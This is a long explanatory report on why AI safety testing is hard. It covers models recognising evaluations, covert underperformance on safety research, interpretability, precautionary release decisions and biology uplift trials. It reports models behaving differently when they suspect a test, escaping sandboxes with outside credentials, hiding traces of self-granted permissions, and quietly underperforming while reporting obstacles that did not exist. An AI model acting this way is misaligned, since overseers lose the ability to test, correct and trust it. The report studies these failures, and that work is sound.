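In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart warned that an advanced system might do this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how well 12 models could tell whether records of conversations and computer tasks came from evaluations or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

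Newer models can recognise a test when asked, and they often consider unprompted whether they are in one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests that the institute ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This makes good behaviour in those runs harder to interpret, although the figure alone doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or behaved differently.

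Anthropic's own results for the model have the same problem. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

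An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model breaks the rules 30% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, testers will see it break the rules in 1.2% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will break the rules in 27% of those. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the 1.2% figure.

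Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like this. The drop from 39% to 3.1% may well reflect better training, and AISI has tried to find out whether such improvements are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether they tried to attack parties outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5, another later Claude model, in none. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better-behaved models.

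In one OpenAI study, models behaved worse when they suspected a test. The researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in an evaluation and in similar cases from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of evaluation cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

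The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. If that guess were right, ignoring the warning would be the right answer. Test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. But the study means that evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

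Some testers have decided that their results are too unreliable to use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

### Covert underperformance

Capability tests have a related weakness, because they assume the model is trying. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had requested the research. The company's researchers had noticed the model dropping working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

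To check this impression, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of both.

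Open refusals don't explain the gap, which was still 5 percentage points after the researchers removed them. It was 4.7 points after they also removed cases where Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back, and shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every case where the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Some of this work, such as training models to evade monitoring, looks harmful out of context. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

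OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. Its leading explanation is excessive caution, though it can't exclude motives that the written reasoning didn't reveal. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI said that a model that objects to a task should still tell the user. It also said that its monitors did not flag most of the original sessions as misbehaviour.

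The finding matters for capability tests even if caution fully explains it. Tests of dangerous abilities use tasks that look harmful, and a model that quietly holds back on them will look less capable than it is. OpenAI showed that a model can hold back without stating an intention to, so a tester who finds nothing suspicious in its reasoning can't be sure that a low score reflects low ability. OpenAI didn't show that models had held back in its tests of dangerous abilities.

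### What tests do establish

The experiment with paired tasks also shows what tests can do. OpenAI couldn't have learned Astra's true ability from either score alone, but because the tasks had the same content, the difference between the scores showed that the framing affected the work. Such comparisons need a weaker assumption than a safety guarantee does, because testers only have to make the two conditions alike in other respects.

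Tests can also help rank models even when the scores are misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in the company's study of warnings, models that did better in the evaluation also tended to do better in real use. A company that runs the same tests on each new version can therefore notice when something has got worse. It still has to check that the tests work on the new version, since newer models may detect that a scenario is artificial when older ones did not.

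Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for situations in which a model misbehaves, and the agents adjust each attempt based on the last. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user. A directed search can find in hours a failure that might take millions of random tests to find. But because the search deliberately targets unusual situations, it can't show how often the failure will happen in ordinary use. OpenAI monitors real work to learn that, but rare failures may take a long time to appear and the monitors may miss them.

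Test results are firmest when they show that a model can do something. Once a model has broken into a simulated network, the people deciding on its release no longer need to argue about whether it can do this, and they can plan safeguards at least strong enough for what the testers saw.

### What interpretability can add

Because behaviour in tests can mislead, researchers also use interpretability, which has already revealed things that behaviour alone did not. In one test Anthropic ran on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave itself a permission it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces and described this as harmless tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that a tool for translating the model's internal activity into words labelled the same step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic said such behaviour was extremely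 rare.

Interpretability may be especially useful against evaluation awareness, because models don't always write down that they suspect a test. Li and colleagues summarise studies that detected signals of this awareness in models' internal activity and found that strengthening or weakening these signals changed the models' behaviour. To check Anthropic's sandbox results, researchers could weaken the signals in Mythos 5.2, rerun the scenarios and see whether the 3.1% goes up.

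Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine records of automated tests of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of them, it found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse, and the percentages don't show that.

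Weakening the signal wouldn't fully settle the matter either, because the change may affect other parts of the model's behaviour. Researchers would then be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use. The tools that put internal activity into words can also be wrong, and Bengio and colleagues' warning about simplifying assumptions applies to these tools.

Like other tests, interpretability tools can reveal a danger but not prove its absence. A clear internal sign of concealment gives a developer good reason to investigate before release. But if the tools find no such sign, the model may have nothing to conceal, or the researchers may not yet know what to look for.

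## From "we cannot rule it out" to "treat it as dangerous"

When tests haven't found a danger but can't rule it out, a developer still has to decide how to handle the model. The usual case for caution has four premises:

1. The available tests cannot exclude the possibility that the model has a catastrophic capability or propensity.
2. If it has one, the harm would be severe and irreversible.
3. Precaution costs little compared with that harm.
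4. Better evidence will not arrive in time for the decision.

Therefore, the developer should treat the model as dangerous until somebody shows otherwise.

You can accept this conclusion without believing that the model is dangerous, and someone who puts the chance at 2% might still do so. The words "until somebody shows otherwise" place the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model freely. The conclusion does not specify what treating a model as dangerous involves, which could be anything from a filter on a few topics to a permanent ban.

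### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reasoned this way when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in 2023, tied safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than the ASL-2 safeguards on Anthropic's earlier models. According to Anthropic, the policy also required ASL-3 if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below the threshold.

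Anthropic ran an uplift trial to measure how much Opus 4 could help people draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write their plans. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times as high. People using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the internet-only score.

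Based on its analysis, Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, and Opus 4 was within that limit. All the participants also made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic nonetheless considered the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

This caution makes more sense given how imprecise the trial was. The groups were very small, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. If the true averages were 38% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true ratio could plausibly be somewhat above 2.8.

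The trial also could not have produced the ratio of 5 at which Anthropic expected significant additional risk, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. A lower ratio could still leave the company unable to clear Opus 4.

Other tests gave mixed results. On long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, and a score above 80% would have been positive evidence that it had. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on another. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

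Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, had ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4, and might remove the new safeguards if further testing cleared the model. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was less guarded. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes him telling TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

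The main drawback for users came from classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the classifiers will inevitably block some legitimate requests. They also need what the company calls a moderate amount of extra computing power. At first they covered only biological weapons, and organisations vetted by Anthropic could get exemptions. A biologist without an exemption might lose some useful answers, but most customers never ask about anything close to the blocked topics.

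### OpenAI's precautionary classification

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this.

Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help make a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model was dangerous but thought releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

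Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon. Both treated their models as dangerous but still sold them, with extra safeguards.

### What "cannot be excluded" leaves out

The premise that tests cannot rule out a danger describes the limits of the tests, so a company that tested its model badly could assert that premise more easily than one that tested thoroughly.

The premise "we cannot rule it out" is also true of countless other hypotheses. Nobody has ruled out that a given model, including any already on sale, will sabotage its users only in 2031, or only when they write to it in Latin. Anyone who wants to act on one of these possibilities needs a reason to pick it over the others.

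Anthropic had positive evidence of danger. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. This evidence made the decision much easier to defend than the words "could not rule out" alone suggest.

A more radical view is that developers should also account for dangers they can't name. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed five companies' safety policies shortly before the Opus 4 decision. They argue that mature industries assume they have "probably missed something important" and allow for it, while AI companies list the dangers they foresee and guard against those. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive models out of its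 commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues think poor understanding calls for more caution. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits.

This is a fair criticism of safety plans that consist of lists. But it doesn't make "we cannot exclude it" a sufficient premise on its own, because Collman and colleagues ask for a number, even a guessed one, and that premise doesn't provide one. Their view also makes precaution much more burdensome, because nobody can build a filter against a danger that nobody has imagined, which leaves stopping as the main precaution.

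### The question the Manhattan Project could answer

Scientists can sometimes rule out a catastrophe. In 1942, scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, asked whether an explosion could get hot enough to set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it. They found that the reactions could not, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later.

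The physicists had a theory that identified the two quantities to compare, so they didn't need to test every kind of bomb in every kind of weather. Without a comparable theory, AI researchers have to run the model and observe what it does. Bethe and Konopinski would have been in much the same position as today's evaluators if their only option had been to set off small bombs and check whether the atmosphere ignited.

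Homeland Security Newswire's article argues that the scientists' discipline carries over to AI even though the technologies differ. The scientists investigated the hypothesis until the evidence was strong enough for the decision they had to make. That is a good standard for how seriously to investigate, but developers who adopt it shouldn't expect the investigation to end in proof.

### How severity can crowd out probability

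The same article warns that once one side of a calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice on the other side seems tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

For Opus 4, the severe outcome was a pandemic, which would require a long chain of events. Somebody would have to want to cause one, get past the safeguards, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Anthropic's trial measured only the quality of written plans, and the plans contained critical errors. Going from "the plans scored 63%" to "we cannot exclude a pandemic" skips the other steps, each of which makes the outcome less likely.

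Supporters of precaution can reply that a large enough harm remains important even after many such steps. Five steps with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of 1 in 100,000. For a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, that is still 100 deaths on average, which would justify a fairly cheap filter. But at a chance of one in a billion, the average is a hundredth of a death. A developer can use the size of the harm to judge how much the probability matters and how hard to work on estimating it.

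Irreversibility needs the same care. A pandemic is irreversible, but a release through the developer's own servers is not.

### When precaution stops being cheap

The premise that precaution costs little held up well for ASL-3. In announcing a new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. But the safeguards it expected to need for more dangerous models might include protecting the weights from the most capable state hackers, and the research organisation RAND describes the security standard for doing so as "currently not possible".

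This was awkward because the old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped the implied promise to pause but did not weaken any safeguards already in use. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved protection against theft by states to the recommendations. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

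The new policy also changed the standard of proof. At certain capability thresholds, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make the strong argument. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards don't yet match theirs.

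Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make AI safe by itself. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic also blamed what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company could add safeguards because of its own doubts but could not persuade competitors and governments to do the same, especially in a political climate hostile to regulation.

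Another problem, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. If saying "we cannot rule it out" triggers a very expensive pause, whoever decides whether to say it has a motive to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Obsolete made a similar complaint in May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4 after dropping an early promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

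Chris Painter, director of METR, which evaluates AI models, liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed limit, a company can justify one small step after another until it has accepted a risk it would once have refused.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They still prefer the change to a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept, and they point out that the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They may be right, but the public has little protection against dangers that are expensive to prevent if a company keeps its promise only until doing so becomes expensive.

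Strict precaution also has worst cases. Blocking a model may delay a medical treatment or weaken defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that people build carelessly or misuse. He also opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Restricting a model can also concentrate power, because the people who built it can still use it when the public can't. Anthropic's policy addresses this danger for models that can automate research by recommending controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". If a government allowed only a few approved companies to use such models, it would need to worry about the same kind of abuse.

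Nobody can rule out these outcomes either, so opponents of restriction can use the four-premise argument, just as they can use maximin. Their warnings about the harm from stopping need particular scrutiny when they come from a company that profits from continuing.

Some precautions fall between a filter and a ban. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei called the delays costly and said the six-week delay was a proactive step, not a response to a particular safety problem. The company planned to use the time to move staff to safety work and set up computer systems that better protect the model weights. A delay like this has a limited cost and a specific benefit, which makes it much easier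 to justify than a pause that lasts until somebody proves that AI is safe.

### Whether better evidence can arrive in time

Some evidence is quick to get. The Opus 4 trial took each participant two days at most. Ten times as many participants would have cut the sampling error to about a third, at a tiny cost compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build a leading model. A larger trial could probably have provided better evidence in time on the narrow question of whether the ratio was above or below 2.8.

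But that question is only a proxy for the one that matters. Anthropic itself describes written plans as a much weaker guide than real attempts, which depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence. Laboratory trials come closer to real attempts but take much longer. Anthropic supported an extensive trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

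Studies that finish late can still confirm that a safeguard is needed, but they can rarely justify removing it from the newest model. If an older model helped novices in the laboratory, a stronger successor probably will too, but the successor might help even if the older model didn't.

A precaution meant to last "until somebody shows otherwise" can stay in place indefinitely if the evidence remains ambiguous. Anthropic called its ASL-3 decision provisional in May 2025. Nine months later the evidence was still ambiguous, and the company's new policy committed it to keeping or improving the ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That is tolerable for a filter, but a provisional ban could become permanent in the same way without anyone deciding that it should.

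### Why ruling a danger out gets harder

Developers can clear a weak model with a simple test. If the model can't answer basic questions about virology, it is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus. Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 worked like this, and the company calls them "rule-out" evaluations. It also uses "rule-in" evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold and often require trials with people.

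Once a model passes a simple test, that test can no longer be used to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. By the time of Opus 4, Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the average expert on a set of virology questions with images. In a programming test, Opus 4 met the standard in 15 of 46 attempts, or about 33%. This was above the 20% limit for ruling out the ability in question, and Anthropic stopped treating the task as a valid rule-out test.

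Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so as models improve, more of them fall into the zone of ambiguity that Anthropic described. Testers then need harder tests, which take longer and cost more.

Developers are also relying more on judgement. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to decide whether Opus 4 could replace an entry-level researcher, and all respondents said it could not. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The problem is worse when models recognise tests, because testers can then place less trust in results that show weak ability or harmless behaviour.

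A strict rule-out standard would eventually classify every new frontier model as dangerous, including any that were harmless. The label would then no longer help a regulator decide which models need the most attention.

### Why the argument supports filters better than bans

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the precaution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would do 10,000 units of harm if unrestricted. A filter costs 1 unit and prevents 80% of the harm, while a ban costs 500 units and prevents all of it.

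The filter prevents 8,000*p* units of harm on average, so it is worth its cost if *p* is above 1/8,000, or about 0.01%. Compared with doing nothing, the ban is worth its cost if *p* is above 5%. But a developer who can use the filter should compare the ban with the filter. The ban prevents only 2,000*p* more units of harm than the filter and costs 499 more, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above about 25%.

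A developer who knows only that the probability is between 0.1% and 10% can choose the filter over both the ban and doing nothing. The four premises are enough for that decision, provided there is reason to think the danger is realistic. Choosing the ban would take much stronger evidence that the model is dangerous.

A filter is also easier to correct than a ban. Users complain when it blocks harmless questions, and the developer can adjust it or exempt people who need the answers. Under a ban, nobody uses the model, so user experience can't reveal that the ban was a mistake.

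The comparison depends heavily on how well the filter works. Collman and colleagues say that protections of this kind tend to fail within days or even minutes of a model's release. If the filter prevented only 10% of the harm, the ban would become the better choice at a probability of about 5.5% instead of 25%. Testers can check how well a filter works much more directly than whether a novice could start a pandemic. Anthropic pays outsiders to try to break its classifiers, and by May 2025 they and other testers had found a few potentially effective methods, which the company said it knew how to fix.

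## Help with biological weapons: what measurement did to a worst case

When Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, the worst case was that a chatbot might let someone with little training make a deadly virus. Researchers have since tested models with exams and with harmless versions of the laboratory work, and the exam results have been much more alarming.

### Exams and computer tasks

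The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts who took parts of it scored 22% on average. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52% and outperformed every expert who had taken it.

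A score like this shows that a model can answer well-posed questions. But a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, so the next step was to test how people performed when they used models.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

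The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them. Users should get better at this with practice, so the study may understate what a more skilled user could achieve. But participants only had to produce answers or code, whereas somebody making a virus also has to do the laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

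Before 2026, hands-on studies were small or short. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience tried a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Anthropic (2025) saw no uplift in its own laboratory study, but the internet-only group also did surprisingly well, which left less room for a model to help.

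The research non-profit Active Site then ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

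Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and blocked them from asking anyone for help online. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus, and participants did them with one that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four people in the model group completed all three core tasks, or 5.2%. In the internet-only group, five people did, or 6.6%.

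The model group did do better on most of the smaller measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, which included a warm-up and an extension. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the full sample, though, none of the differences in success on individual tasks was statistically significant.

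The models seem to have helped people start tasks more than finish them. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". On the task that needed the most design work, the model group requested materials sooner than the internet-only group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

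### What nine successes can show

The risk ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, so people with models succeeded about four-fifths as often as people without them. But this estimate comes from only nine successes, and its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Ten successes in the model group would have been twice the number in the internet-only group, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven if models made no difference. The model group would have needed about 13 successes to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

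Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and completion of the full core sequence 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned analysis. It still seems the better guide to the size of the effect, because it uses far more than nine successes.

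An effect of that size could matter, and the trial can't exclude it. If the true ratio for the core tasks were 1.32, then out of a thousand similar novices with the same laboratory and eight weeks, about 87 would succeed instead of 66. But the trial's results count heavily against the idea that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virus-makers, since 73 of the 77 people who had access to them failed.

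In the internet-only group, about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks without any AI model. Two months before the trial's results were published, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on hands-on skill as a barrier. The group's five successes give that argument some support, but they also mean that a novice who succeeds with a chatbot might have succeeded without it.

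Findings from AISI, the UK's testing institute, look more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recreating a virus. AISI also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping people troubleshoot. The first finding fits the Active Site trial, because a feasible plan is much easier to produce than a virus. The second doesn't show how many of those novices would have succeeded with the internet alone, which is why the Active Site trial's comparison group is valuable.

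### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

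| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was large enough to refute the median prediction for the model group. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer doing so would have been about one in a million.

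The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions. There were only 17 of them, so this could be partly chance. Experts may also forget how hard a procedure is for a beginner. Either way, a government that had relied on expert opinion about this question in 2025 would probably have overestimated how much the models helped.

### Why the estimate of an outbreak barely moved

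Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, defined as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty didn't change their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

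This is more reasonable than it looks. The question covered any human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents and attacks by experts or states, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about those.

The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions suggest how much of the risk they attributed to novices. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the model group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A straight line through the first two estimates gives a risk of about 0.2% if nobody succeeds. This roughly implies that about two-thirds of the risk they saw at a 5% success rate had nothing to do with novices who use chatbots, and no result from this kind of trial could have removed it.

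The answers aren't fully consistent. The median forecaster originally expected 27% of the model group to succeed, which on this line implies an outbreak risk of about 0.7%, not 0.3%. People find it hard to be precise about such small probabilities, and the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. The drop from 0.3% to 0.2% is weak evidence on its own.

Forecasters also had to consider the models of 2028, not those of 2025. After seeing the results, they knew that the 2025 models had helped less than they expected, but they still thought later models would improve. They predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

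Under expected-value reasoning, a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a reason to spend about a third less on preventing such an outbreak, while a worst-case reasoner would spend the same. The trial left a case for a cheap filter on dangerous questions, but it weakened the case for much more expensive measures based on how much mid-2025 models could help novices.

### Why trials lag behind releases

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited the trial as evidence on laboratory tasks. The trial appears to remain the best public evidence of its kind, though the models it tested are now well behind the frontier.

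One of the researchers who ran the trial wrote in a personal post for METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but a trial like this one needs many weeks in the laboratory. Researchers must first design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. A team of four worked on this trial full-time for more than a year.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark. According to the post, skilled staff are scarcer than money, particularly people who can run such a complicated trial. The post proposes two trials a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each release measure the right thing. At the same price, this would cost about $4 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training one leading model.

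This proposal suits only closed models, because a company can still tighten their safeguards if a trial reveals more danger than expected. Even for closed models, the author wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to build.

The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of its job is to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Some of the money may go to more measurement, and repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be a good early use of it.

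### Experts may gain more than novices

A novice has to learn nearly everything, while a trained biologist may be held back by only a few gaps in knowledge. A biologist can also ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. There are far fewer biologists than novices, but each would need less help, so a model could become dangerous when used by biologists before it becomes dangerous when used by novices.

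In 2026 Anthropic ran a planning trial with biologists who had PhD-level training but no background in weapons. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for recreating a virus. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for the six who had only the internet. This is substantial uplift, though the comparison group was very small.

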